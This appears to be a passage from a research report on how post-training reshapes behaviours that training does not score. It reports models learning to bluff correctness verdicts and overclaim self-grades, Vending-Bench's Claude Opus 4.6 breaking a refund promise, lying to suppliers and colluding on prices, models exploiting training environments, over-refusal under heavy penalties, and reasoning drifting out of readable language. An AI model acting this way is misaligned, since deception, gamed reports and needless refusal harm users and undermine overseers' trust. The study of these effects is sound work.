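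Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. People care about the sum of four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only two of them, advertising revenue and the quality of engagement. The figures below show one possible path.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Community well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
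| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The first half of the optimisation helps because revenue and engagement were scarce. After that, the objective keeps rising while the total falls. The loss is small here because the attributes cannot fall below 0. It could be much larger if community well-being could fall far below 0.

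A developer can avoid the loss by making the machine leave the omitted attributes as they are, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain, or by repeatedly changing the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as how much value people get from it per unit of budget. At the start of the example, revenue and engagement have seven times the sensitivity of the other two attributes, so they are the right ones to optimise. Midway, all four sensitivities are equal, and the developer should stop. Changing the objective works if the machine doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. It also requires someone to know the state of community well-being, which was too hard to measure.

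The theorems assume that everything competes for one budget and that the machine optimises its objective completely. Neither assumption always holds in training. A warning in the coding agent's closing message takes almost no resources away from the repair, and a KL penalty or early stopping keeps training from optimising the score completely. So the theorems show how bad competition can become, but not which unscored behaviours compete with the score.

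### When a bluff pays better than an attempt

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured this kind of competition directly. They asked a model whether a short program was correct. A "buggy" answer has to include an input on which the program fails, and a checker can test that input. No test can fully confirm a "correct" answer, so the reward for every such answer is a fixed amount, b. The reward is r for a working counterexample and zero for one that fails.

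When the program is buggy, answering "correct" is a bluff that always receives a reward of b. An honest attempt receives r with probability p, the model's success rate at finding counterexamples, so its expected reward is pr. If p is 0.7 and r is 1, bluffing has the higher expected reward when b exceeds 0.7. Suppose b is 0.8 and a group of eight samples contains four bluffs and four attempts. The group's expected average reward is 0.75. The bluffs are 0.05 above it and the attempts average 0.05 below it, so training makes bluffs more common.

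This predicts that honesty survives when pr/b is above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction in seven conditions, measuring p before reinforcement learning. In two conditions, models judged Python code. In four, they solved logic puzzles by deciding whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. The last used school mathematics with the roles reversed, so that the safe answer was "I don't know" and the failure was falsely claiming ignorance. They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict in at most 20 percent of the relevant cases at the end. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed.

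Runs that started at a ratio below 1 usually collapsed, but some that started just below 1 recovered. Training on checked attempts makes the model better at them, so its success rate, p, rises even as bluffs become more common. With r at 1 and b at 0.74, a model that starts at p = 0.7 can still end up honest if p passes 0.74 before the model has almost stopped making honest attempts. On the easier logic puzzles, four runs that started at a ratio of 0.95 fell to between 6 and 48 percent honest, then climbed back to between 68 and 85 percent as p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. Both runs that started at a ratio of 0.80 collapsed and did not recover.

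To test whether the improvement in p caused the recovery, Bottman and Oblomkov trained other models with random rewards. They rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the starting model's success rate, without checking the counterexample or proof. The average reward was initially the same as in the checked runs, but better attempts did not increase it. In nine pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine runs with random rewards collapsed, while five of the nine checked runs survived and two ended in between.

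### How one verdict carries over to other cases

The comparison of pr with b leaves out the programs that are correct. Training reinforces the answer "correct" for those programs, and because buggy programs look similar to the model, it starts calling them "correct" too. This is the second way an unscored behaviour can degrade, through its link to something the score rewards elsewhere. The linear predictor had the same side effect when learning to ask about vague requests taught the agent not to ask about clear ones.

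The effect can be large. At a ratio of 1.25, which should favour honesty, one code model's rate of spotting buggy programs fell to 26 percent after ten training steps, compared with 92 percent in a run without any correct programs. But with no correct programs to discourage false alarms, the model in that second run was calling every correct program buggy within 30 steps. Both code models trained at 1.25 on the full mix were still recovering when training ended.

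The link also works in the other direction, so a developer can't solve the problem by making the reward for counterexamples as large as possible. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that a ratio above about 2.2 would lead their code models to call correct programs buggy. After training at a ratio of 2, the two models recognised 79 and 78 percent of correct programs, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they recognised only 45 and 52 percent. With p at 0.7 and r at 1, the developer would want b to be between about 0.32 and 0.7.

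Within these limits, the order of training matters. If the developer first rewards checked attempts generously, p rises and the correct programs stabilize, and the developer can then reduce that reward. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a ratio of 0.92 on the harder logic puzzles. Models trained at that ratio from the start fell to 4 to 15 percent honest and ended at 20 to 47 percent. Models first trained with a reward only for valid proofs and refutations never fell below 67 percent.

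The collapsed models still represented the difference between statements that followed from the rules and statements that didn't, but they had stopped reporting it, so "bluffing" is a fair description. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the internal activity of the model for the easier puzzles, to predict whether a statement followed from the rules. After a collapse, the classifier still usually scored statements that followed higher than ones that didn't.

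The models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps, and many results near the threshold come from a single run. For the code models, the measured threshold could be anywhere between 0.95 and 2. The rule also depends on the algorithm. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't divide the rewards by their spread within each group, as the standard version of their algorithm does. They calculate that doing so would shift the threshold on the easier puzzles so that bluffing would win only if b exceeded r. A developer could not safely apply the figure of 1 to a different training setup without retesting it.

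IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment, presented at a conference in 2026, in which models answered questions and then graded themselves. Only some of the grades were audited. When audits were rare, the models learned to claim that they were right whether or not they were. In another test, training on word overlap produced summaries that scored well but were less useful. The researchers put these loopholes in deliberately, so the results don't show how often ordinary task suites contain them.

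### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

If someone asks a model how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight, the model should ask for it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 questions like this one, which a model shouldn't answer directly because they lack information, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. A reply counts as abstaining if it expresses uncertainty or points out the problem.

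Kirichenko and colleagues then compared versions of Tülu 3 saved after each training stage. Imitation and preference training mostly made the model better at abstaining, though not when a question lacked needed context. The final stage, RLVR on mathematics and checkable instructions, made it worse at abstaining. They suggest that a clear-cut reward for correct answers affects how a model handles questions that have no correct answer.

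Their best-known figure is an average 24 percent drop in abstention for two reasoning models compared with the ordinary assistants they came from. But both models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1, learned by imitating written reasoning, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues found the same pattern in a second, smaller Qwen model, which went from 1,136 unanswered questions to 102 after imitation and 103 after reinforcement learning. They say such degradation is neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR.

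Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, isolated the effect of reinforcement learning better. They tested four models before and after training on about 40,000 competition problems. Every problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30 percent of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 percent afterwards. The other three models also declined less often after training.

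All the training problems had answers, so the training gave the model the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in benchmarks.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10 percent of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" only on those. The same model now declined 85 percent of the unanswerable word problems. It also declined 99 percent of a set of unanswerable factual questions, although it had trained only on mathematics. A model that couldn't tell the two kinds of problem apart and solved half of the answerable ones would earn 0.45 on average by always answering and 0.1 by always declining, so it would keep answering. The models that improved must therefore have learned to recognise at least some unanswerable problems.

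The repair lowered the model's accuracy from 90 to 85 percent on school mathematics and from 57 to 50 percent on a set of competition problems. It barely worked on the smallest of the four models, which needed a mix with 30 percent unanswerable problems. Since Song and colleagues measured accuracy only on mathematics, the 99 percent might partly reflect a tendency to decline factual questions that do have answers.

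Penalizing wrong answers can make a model too cautious. In the school mathematics condition, Bottman and Oblomkov gave 1 point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. As with a confidence target, guessing raises the expected score only if the penalty is low enough. For their model, which was right 70 percent of the time, the limit was about 2.3. In both runs with a much heavier penalty, the model ended up answering "I don't know" to nearly every question. A confidence target carries the same risk if a developer sets it above the model's average success rate before the model has learned which questions it can answer.

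Models' answers often seem to leave out uncertainty that appears in their reasoning or internal activity. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models expressed doubts in their reasoning but still gave definite answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models recognise internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to say so. In a 2026 study described by Bottman and Oblomkov, imitation training damaged a model's use of "I don't know", but its internal activity still separated answerable from unanswerable questions. This helps explain why a few unanswerable problems, or even an instruction describing when to abstain, can restore so much abstention.

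### Restraint when the aim is to win

Early evidence came from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan, Chan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It contains 134 text games in which a player reads a story and chooses what to do next. The researchers labelled scenes for harm, deception and the pursuit of power, none of which directly affected the score. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to earn points behaved less morally than one that chose at random. Simple methods, such as adding moral instructions to a language model's prompt, reduced the harm but sometimes lowered the score. The trained agent was a small game-playing network with no prior training in good conduct, so the result is weak evidence of how a modern assistant would change under similar training.

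Vending-Bench, a simulation from the company Andon Labs, has a model run a vending machine business for a simulated year, with instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had made more money than any previous model. Andon Labs also reported that the model had promised a customer a refund and not paid it, and had told suppliers that it bought exclusively from them although it was also buying from others. In a version with competing machines, the model arranged with its rivals to keep prices up.

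The pressure here came from the instructions, since nobody trained the model on its balance. The case shows that a capable assistant may give up honesty for money when told that only money counts, though this model may have treated the business as a game. The case doesn't show that reinforcement learning made the model more willing to give up honesty. To test that, researchers would have to run the same model before and after training it on profit.

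*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) did something similar with smaller models, using training environments that a model could exploit in harmful ways. In one environment, larger chat models, which had been through safety training, showed little or no harmful exploitation. Two models of the same size without safety training exploited it about as much as the smallest chat models did. The paper's explanation is that safety training makes harmful attempts so rare that reinforcement learning hardly ever rewards one. In eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, a model that tries something harmful once in 10,000 attempts will probably make one harmful attempt at most, while a model that does so once in 100 will make about 80. But whether safety training reduced or increased harmful exploitation depended on the environment's design.

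### Studies in which safety survived

In the best-known contrary result, training on checkable tasks left safety roughly unchanged. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, gave five sets of harmful requests to Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics or code. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points. In two models trained instead to imitate written reasoning, it rose by 25 points.

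The change varied between models. On the largest set of requests, the rate of harmful answers rose in four of the six models trained with RLVR. The largest rise, from 9.9 to 15.7 percent in the 32-billion-parameter model, is too big to attribute to chance in the choice of requests. The rate fell in the other two models, both versions of a mathematics model that had given harmful answers to 63 percent of the requests before training. For models that start out fairly safe, the evidence therefore fits a small decline in safety better than an improvement. That decline is still much smaller than the one from imitation, although the two imitation models also learned from different data.

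Cho and colleagues explain the stability with the same formula that describes training with a KL penalty. Let s be the chance that a way of answering is safe, g the chance that it succeeds, and w = exp(g/τ) the factor by which training multiplies its probability. At the optimum, the average safety of the answers to a given input changes by at most

|Cov(s, w)| / E(w),

where E(w) is the average of w, and Cov(s, w) measures how closely s and w vary together in the reference model. If safe answers succeed as often as unsafe ones, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. For Model B's candour, the expression gives 22 percentage points, which is the whole of its fall.

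A safe solution to a mathematics problem is no less likely to be right than an unsafe one, so training on mathematics should do little to favor unsafe answers. But declining to answer is never the correct solution to an answerable problem. This is probably why RLVR can leave a model's refusals of harmful requests nearly intact while sharply reducing how often it says "I don't know". The formula can't be the whole explanation, though, because it doesn't cover inputs that are missing from training, and this training included no harmful requests.

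### Which of the agent's habits are at risk

For the coding agent, the important question is what each habit does to its chance of passing the tests.

| Habit | Effect on the score | Likely effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Trying a repair on large files before finishing | Raises it | More common |
| Mentioning a remaining doubt after a good repair | None | Little change, unless doubts go with failure |
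| Stopping to say that it can't find the fault | Gives up any chance of a reward | Less common |
| Leaving a colleague's file alone when editing it would make the tests pass | Lowers it | Less common |

The company can estimate some of these effects before training by sampling several hundred attempts from the reference model and comparing the average reward of attempts that show a habit with that of attempts that don't. If attempts in which the agent asks before editing a shared file pass 30 percent of the time, and the others pass 50 percent of the time, training will probably make asking rarer. The company could then reward asking directly, or change the task so that asking gets a useful reply and no longer lowers the chance of passing.

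This comparison works only for habits that appear in the samples, so it can't cover a server that no task includes. The comparison can also go out of date, as it did in the logic puzzles when honest attempts became more successful, so the company would need to repeat it as the agent improves.

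## Experiments that separate pretraining, later training and chance

The company can sample attempts from the reference model to learn which habits training will probably change, but not where those habits came from. The agent may ask before editing a shared file because of its pretraining, its later training, or chance. To separate these causes, researchers train several models, varying one factor at a time.

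### Varying one thing at a time

Suppose the company has two pretrained models, A and B, and two sets of post-training tasks. It trains each model on each set with three seeds, which makes 12 agents. It then gives each agent the job that involves another firm's server and records how often the agent asks before using the password. The table shows invented averages over the three seeds, in percent.

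| | Task set 1 | Task set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 |
| Model B | 40 | 30 |

Changing the pretrained model changes the rate by 30 points, and changing the tasks changes it by 10. Whether the 10-point difference is likely to be chance depends on how much the rate varies between seeds. If agents that differ only in their seed have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two averages of six agents has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 10-point difference is probably real. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the standard error is nearly 12, and the difference could easily be chance.

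*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares repeating a training run with a new seed to measuring an object twice to check a ruler's precision. In its experiments, the variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that researchers usually report.

The causes can also interact. If model B's agents had asked 60 percent of the time after task set 2, that set would lower the rate in model A and raise it in model B, so there would be no general answer to how much the tasks matter. The results also depend on what is compared, since two nearly identical task sets would make later training look unimportant even if its real influence were large.

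### Thirty-two biases in twelve models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky used this design in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to study cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. In a test of one such bias, anchoring, a model has to decide what share of a factory's testing equipment to use for a new procedure. In one version of the question, it first has to say whether it would use more than 74 percent. The model's score is positive, up to 1, if that figure raises its answers, 0 if it makes no difference, and negative if it lowers them.

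Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 biases in models based on OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They chose this pair because the finished versions had opposite tendencies on some biases, and either pretraining or later training could have caused the difference. OLMo's later training had used Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5's had used Flan, which covers over 1,000 language tasks. They trained each model on each set separately, with three random seeds per combination. The table gives the average score for three of the biases, with the lowest and highest scores among the seeds in brackets.

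| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable | −0.20 (−0.26 to −0.14) | −0.23 (−0.31 to −0.06) | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.10) | 0.10 (0.09 to 0.11) |
| Choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently | 0.52 (0.32 to 0.66) | 0.47 (0.36 to 0.58) | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22) | 0.11 (−0.06 to 0.29) |
| Giving more weight to negative information | −0.20 (−0.68 to 0.10) | 0.28 (0.02 to 0.61) | −0.19 (−0.45 to 0.21) | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.12) |

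In the first two rows, the scores depend on the pretrained model and hardly change with the later data. In the last row, the average scores seem to depend on the later data, but scores vary so much between seeds that this could be chance.

To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space. Models with different pretraining were on average 12 percent further apart than models with the same pretraining, and the corresponding figure for instruction data was 4 percent. The researchers also used a standard measure of how well groups separate, where 1 means complete separation and 0 means the groups overlap. The result was 0.104 for groups based on pretraining, 0.028 for groups based on instruction data and 0.014 for random groups.

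The same pattern appeared in six models that other teams had made by training Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, another set of conversations. This is a useful check because those teams trained all the weights, while the main experiment trained only a small set of added weights, which might have limited the influence of the later data.

Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, but a separation of 0.104 is weak, largely because of chance. For most of the 32 biases, the seed influenced the score more than pretraining or instruction data did. Belief in a conclusion and the wording of facts, in the first two rows of the table, are exceptions. Itzhak and colleagues call the effect of the seed modest because bias scores varied only slightly more between seeds than scores on a knowledge test did. In the scores they list for the 12 models, however, differences between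 seeds account for about 78 percent of the variation in a typical bias, pretraining for 12 percent, instruction data for 6 percent, and the combination of model and data for the rest. These shares are rough because they rest on three seeds per combination. They suggest that researchers can see the effect of pretraining across many biases or many runs, but that they can usually tell little about where one bias in one model came from.

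Even the 12 percent may not all be due to pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture.

### Luck during pretraining

Every pretrained model in that study came from a single pretraining run, so an apparent effect of pretraining could be partly due to luck in that run. Yang and Park (2026) measured this kind of luck in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small models on the same statements about cities, such as the distance between two of them, and changed only the starting values and the order of the data. They then trained each model to calculate an angle from the positions of four cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

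The models' final pretraining losses were within 5 percent of each other, but their best accuracy on the mixed groups ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Yang and Park also repeated the later training of seven models with 14 seeds each. The clearly good and clearly bad models mostly stayed that way, and only those near the borderline varied much. In this setting, chance mattered more during pretraining than afterwards.

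This luck may not be visible in a pretrained model's answers. Yang and Park trained two poor models to copy the internal activity of one of the best, and the poor models' accuracy on the mixed groups rose to 27 and 28 percent. Training them to copy the good model's outputs made their outputs more like its own but didn't help. A company that compared two pretrained models only by sampling their answers could therefore miss a difference that affects what they learn later. The task was artificial and the models were tiny, but Chang and colleagues' result on jailbreaks suggests something similar, since it depended more on the pretraining run than on its data.

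### Opinions and the data that teach them

Studies of stated opinions find a larger role for later training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models separately on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with an earlier assistant, and Alpaca, a dataset of artificial instructions and answers. At many points during training, the researchers asked the models 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, covering 11 topics. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

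The models' stances changed early in training and depended on the dataset. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer from the smaller Llama model by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9 percent of training. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by only 1 point, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15. People mainly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, but these changes matched the stances in the data. About 72 percent of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral, and 67 percent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

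Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on choices that people or other models had made between pairs of answers. They report little further change, though one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. In the standard datasets for this stage, the better and worse answers usually differ in style but express much the same opinion. When the researchers wrote pairs with opposite opinions, the result depended on the algorithm. When support for immigration was rewarded, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs directly, raised it by 53 points. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, didn't change it when used with a KL penalty. Weakening the penalty allowed more change.

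Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions more tightly. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually gave different answers. They made 11 training sets in which the share of answers from one group rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They trained three pretrained models by imitation and then, in some cases, used GRPO (a reinforcement learning method), DPO, or both in either order.

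On reworded versions of training questions, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the training answers. If 70 percent of those answers were Democratic, a model would give Democratic answers more than 70 percent of the time. The choice and order of training methods affected the size of this exaggeration more than the choice of pretrained model did. The exaggeration also appeared when the researchers repeated the training with two more seeds.

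The preference carried over to questions the training didn't cover, but less strongly. It moved with the mixture when one group supplied between 30 and 70 percent of the answers, and then levelled off. The trait view predicts this kind of interpolation, although the uncovered questions came from the same surveys as the training questions.

These findings seem to conflict with the result on cognitive biases, possibly because the later training data differed in how many examples of the behaviour it contained. WildChat and Alpaca contain many answers that express opinions, and Liu and colleagues trained on opinions deliberately. Tulu-2 and Flan probably contain far fewer examples that would teach a model to be swayed by an irrelevant number. If so, later training had the most influence where it included examples of the behaviour, and the influence of pretraining remained visible elsewhere. The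 linear predictor followed the same pattern. The choice of models may also have contributed, because OLMo and T5 differ more from each other than two recent chat models do. Bhatia and colleagues didn't try to measure the contribution of pretraining, so their result can't show that it was small. Tice and colleagues changed only the pretraining text and found that much of the effect remained after identical later training.

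*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* suggests that pretraining can supply several possible patterns of behaviour, from which imitation training picks one. The paper tested OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 at different stages of post-training on tasks such as naming a random digit. Before post-training, the favourite digits depended heavily on the wording of the request. Imitation training made the model use nearly the same probabilities for every wording, and these closely matched the pretrained model's probabilities for one of the wordings. Later stages mostly made the favourite digits more common.

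### Removing an earlier preference

Later training may also hide an earlier preference without removing it. Liu and colleagues took a model with a strong political preference and trained it on a balanced set of answers. A second round of imitation removed the preference, but DPO left most of it in place. For some models, no mixture of answers could restore the balance when the training included GRPO.

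Two models could also show the same preference when tested but differ in how easily further training changes it, and the test would not reveal that difference. Liu and colleagues took models that favoured Democratic answers after three stages of training, then trained them further on Republican ones. Models that had also favoured Democratic answers after the first stage switched their answers on 28 percent of questions, compared with 83 percent for models that had favoured Republican answers at that stage.

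Data with no opinions in it can pass on a preference too. Liu and colleagues had models with strong preferences answer questions about mathematics, general knowledge and everyday reasoning, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models moved towards their teachers' political, religious or educational group. A company that varies the later training data but takes its answers from another developer's model may also be varying the preferences passed on from that model.

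### How far reinforcement learning moves a model

Developers can run reinforcement learning for much longer than in these experiments, and a long run might gradually erase what the model learned in pretraining. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. Some versions imitated worked answers, and others learned from a pass-or-fail reward without a KL penalty. They then tested older skills such as programming and common sense, which reinforcement learning left nearly unchanged as the model improved at its new task. Imitation reduced these skills, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

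How much a model forgot depended on how far it had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. This divergence explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96 percent in a small network that the researchers could train to completion.

That network was given images of handwritten digits and had to answer with any even digit for an even one and any odd digit for an odd one. Suppose that, given a 4, it at first answers "4" 60 percent of the time, "8" 20 percent of the time and an odd digit otherwise. The always-correct solution nearest to this original behavior answers "4" 75 percent of the time and "8" 25 percent, keeping the same 3-to-1 ratio. Reinforcement learning tends to end near this solution because it rewards answers the network already gives. Imitating a teacher who labels every even digit "2" requires a much larger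 change.

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained the network to imitate labels chosen to match the correct solution nearest its starting point. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, so staying close to the starting point protects old behaviour, whatever the training method.

This is encouraging for habits that a suite doesn't score, but the tests mostly measured skills. The researchers also note that running reinforcement learning to completion on a language model takes a lot of compute, and their language-model results therefore provide little evidence about very long runs. Theoretical work by Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan gives another reason for caution. In their mixture of an old and a new behaviour, one method that strongly favours high rewards can eliminate the old behaviour completely if the KL penalty is too weak.

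### Reasoning that the reward doesn't score

A model's written reasoning is a good place to look for erosion, because many rewards depend only on the final answer. In some recent models, the reasoning has become hard for people to follow. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that under RLVR a model's reasoning can move arbitrarily far from human language without lowering its reward. The proof doesn't show that such unlimited drift happens. Training by imitation limits drift, because the model is copying a fixed body of text.

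They also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn, and conclude that improving a model's performance may leave developers unable to read its reasoning. The proof supports a weaker conclusion, because its measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that reasoned in perfect English and always answered correctly would still count as having drifted without limit.

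Their experiments are better evidence about what happens in practice. They trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on school mathematics, by RLVR and by imitation, with five seeds each. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they showed three other models part of it without the question and asked them to guess the answer it was leading to.

For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after imitation, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference. Before training, Qwen gave the right answer to about 61 percent of the problems, but it often lost credit by carrying on with a new problem afterwards. Much of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma could solve very few problems at first, so they had more to learn.

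This would reconcile the result with *RL's Razor*. Reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its starting point when the model can earn the reward with behavior it already has, but the model's unscored habits may change when it has to find something new. With only three models, though, some other difference between Qwen and the other two could explain the result. The comparison with imitation also doesn't show how much of the gap comes from RLVR damaging the reasoning and how much from copying well-written solutions improving it.

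Chance may affect the direction of the drift. Llama and Gemma models trained by RLVR with different seeds understood one another's reasoning less well than models trained by imitation did. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run produced its own way of writing. But the result would be the same if the reasoning had become harder for any reader to understand. A stricter test would check whether each model understands its own reasoning better than it understands the others'.

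### From answers to actions

The experiments measured answers to survey questions, errors of judgment in written tests and the clarity of mathematical reasoning. None of the models had the chance to use somebody else's password, and a model could say that passwords are private and still use one when a task depends on it. Anthropic found that good conduct in chat didn't carry over well to work with tools, which suggests that the influence of each training stage could also be different there. The seed's share could change too, since its effect on safety scores was much smaller than the swings in some of the biases.

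The language models in these studies had at most 11 billion parameters, and their later training was shorter than is standard at leading developers. Repeating the 12-agent experiment with three lengths of reinforcement learning would take 36 runs, which is affordable for a small model but not for one of the largest. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI came closest to an experiment at that scale when they changed part of the reinforcement learning data, but they didn't vary the starting model or the seed. No developer has published an experiment that varies all three at that scale.

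## Whether adding more tasks closes the gap

A company that can't tell where its agent's habits come from can still add tasks. It could write tasks that involve another firm's server, a colleague's files, or a customer in a hurry, and hope that few situations are eventually left unscored. Whether this works depends on which tasks it adds. Fixing a thousand more bugs in the same kind of container may teach the agent nothing about how to treat other people's property. But a few tasks that force it to choose between two habits may change its behaviour in many others.

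### Counting the combinations

Suppose thirty yes-or-no circumstances can affect what the agent should do, such as whether the server belongs to another firm, whether somebody has given permission, and whether the deadline is today. These combine in 2³⁰ ways, or about 1.07 billion. A suite of 100,000 distinct tasks covers less than 0.01 percent of them. At $200 per task, the low end of the prices that Barber and Denain heard, a task for every combination would cost about $215 billion.

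Yet eight tasks are enough to cover all four yes-or-no combinations of any two of the thirty circumstances. None of the circumstances holds in the first task, and each holds in a different set of four of the other seven tasks. There are 35 such sets, enough for all thirty circumstances. Any two circumstances, such as another firm's server and a deadline today, are both absent from the first task. Because their sets of four differ, each holds in some task without the other. Both hold together in at least one task, because two sets of four can't fit into seven tasks without overlapping.

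Whether more tasks close the gap therefore depends on how many circumstances must combine before the right conduct changes. If the agent should ask whenever the server belongs to another firm and nobody has given permission, only two circumstances must combine, and the eight tasks will include a case where both hold. The table shows how well a suite of 100,000 tasks covers larger combinations, assuming each circumstance holds at random in half the tasks.

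| Circumstances that must combine | Share of combinations in the suite |
|---|---|
| 10 | Practically all |
| 15 | 95 percent |
| 20 | 9 percent |
| 30 | Less than 0.01 percent |

Tasks taken from ordinary work rarely include unusual combinations of circumstances. If three circumstances each occur in one job in 1,000, independently of one another, all three occur together in one job in a billion. A suite of 100,000 tasks taken from real projects will almost certainly miss that combination, so someone has to think of it and build a task that includes it.

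Including a combination also doesn't mean that the agent learns from it correctly. Eight tasks can reveal a fault, but each contains 435 pairs of circumstances, so a failure doesn't show which pair caused it. The tasks are even less informative as training data. Eight targets can't determine thirty weights, just as one target couldn't determine three in the linear predictor, so much of what the agent does would still depend on pretraining and chance. The count also covers only circumstances that somebody has listed.

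### A coin in a different place

The best-known experiment on this point used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained small networks on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the trained agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which earned the same score in training as going for the coin, so another 100,000 levels of the same kind would not have separated the two goals.

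Langosco and colleagues then trained other agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Randomizing its position in just 2 percent of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and doing so in more levels helped further.

Always running right would have lost an agent very little reward. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained only on the usual levels collected a moved coin 59 percent of the time, perhaps mostly by running into it by chance. At that rate, an agent that always ran right would miss the coin in 41 percent of levels where it had been moved. If such levels made up 2 percent of training, the agent would lose less than 1 percent of its total reward.

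For the coding agent, the equivalent of moving the coin is a task in which the agent loses the reward if it uses somebody else's password and earns it if it asks for access. Bug-fixing tasks in sealed containers can't distinguish an agent that respects other people's property from one that uses whatever it can reach, because both behave identically when the container holds nothing that belongs to anyone else.

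How much variation an agent needs is hard to predict. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placed the coin at random within the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find it anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with cheese in the top right corner, the agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

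In another maze, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, although its training had never favoured colour over shape. The results were consistent across several random seeds, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Something about the network or the training algorithm probably makes some features easier to learn than others.

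These networks had no pretraining. A language model has already learned a good deal about passwords and ownership from pretraining, so it may need fewer examples to learn the intended rule. It could also learn shortcuts that a small game-playing network couldn't, such as recognising the style of a test.

### More levels and more environments

An environment is a setting for tasks, with its own rules and tools. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) criticizes researchers for using "environment scaling" to mean three different practices: collecting more attempts in a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under the same rules, and building worlds with new rules. The 100,000 CoinRun levels were more tasks under the same rules, and so are the bugs a company adds to its suite. A job with different owners, permissions and people to ask would have new rules.

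The cleanest test of variety comes from *RLVE*, for which Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 small environments, including sorting numbers, solving Sudoku puzzles and finding integrals. Each can generate endless problems and check the answers. They trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 environments held out of training. More environments consistently gave better results. Since even one environment supplies unlimited problems, the improvement must have come from variety rather than the amount of data.

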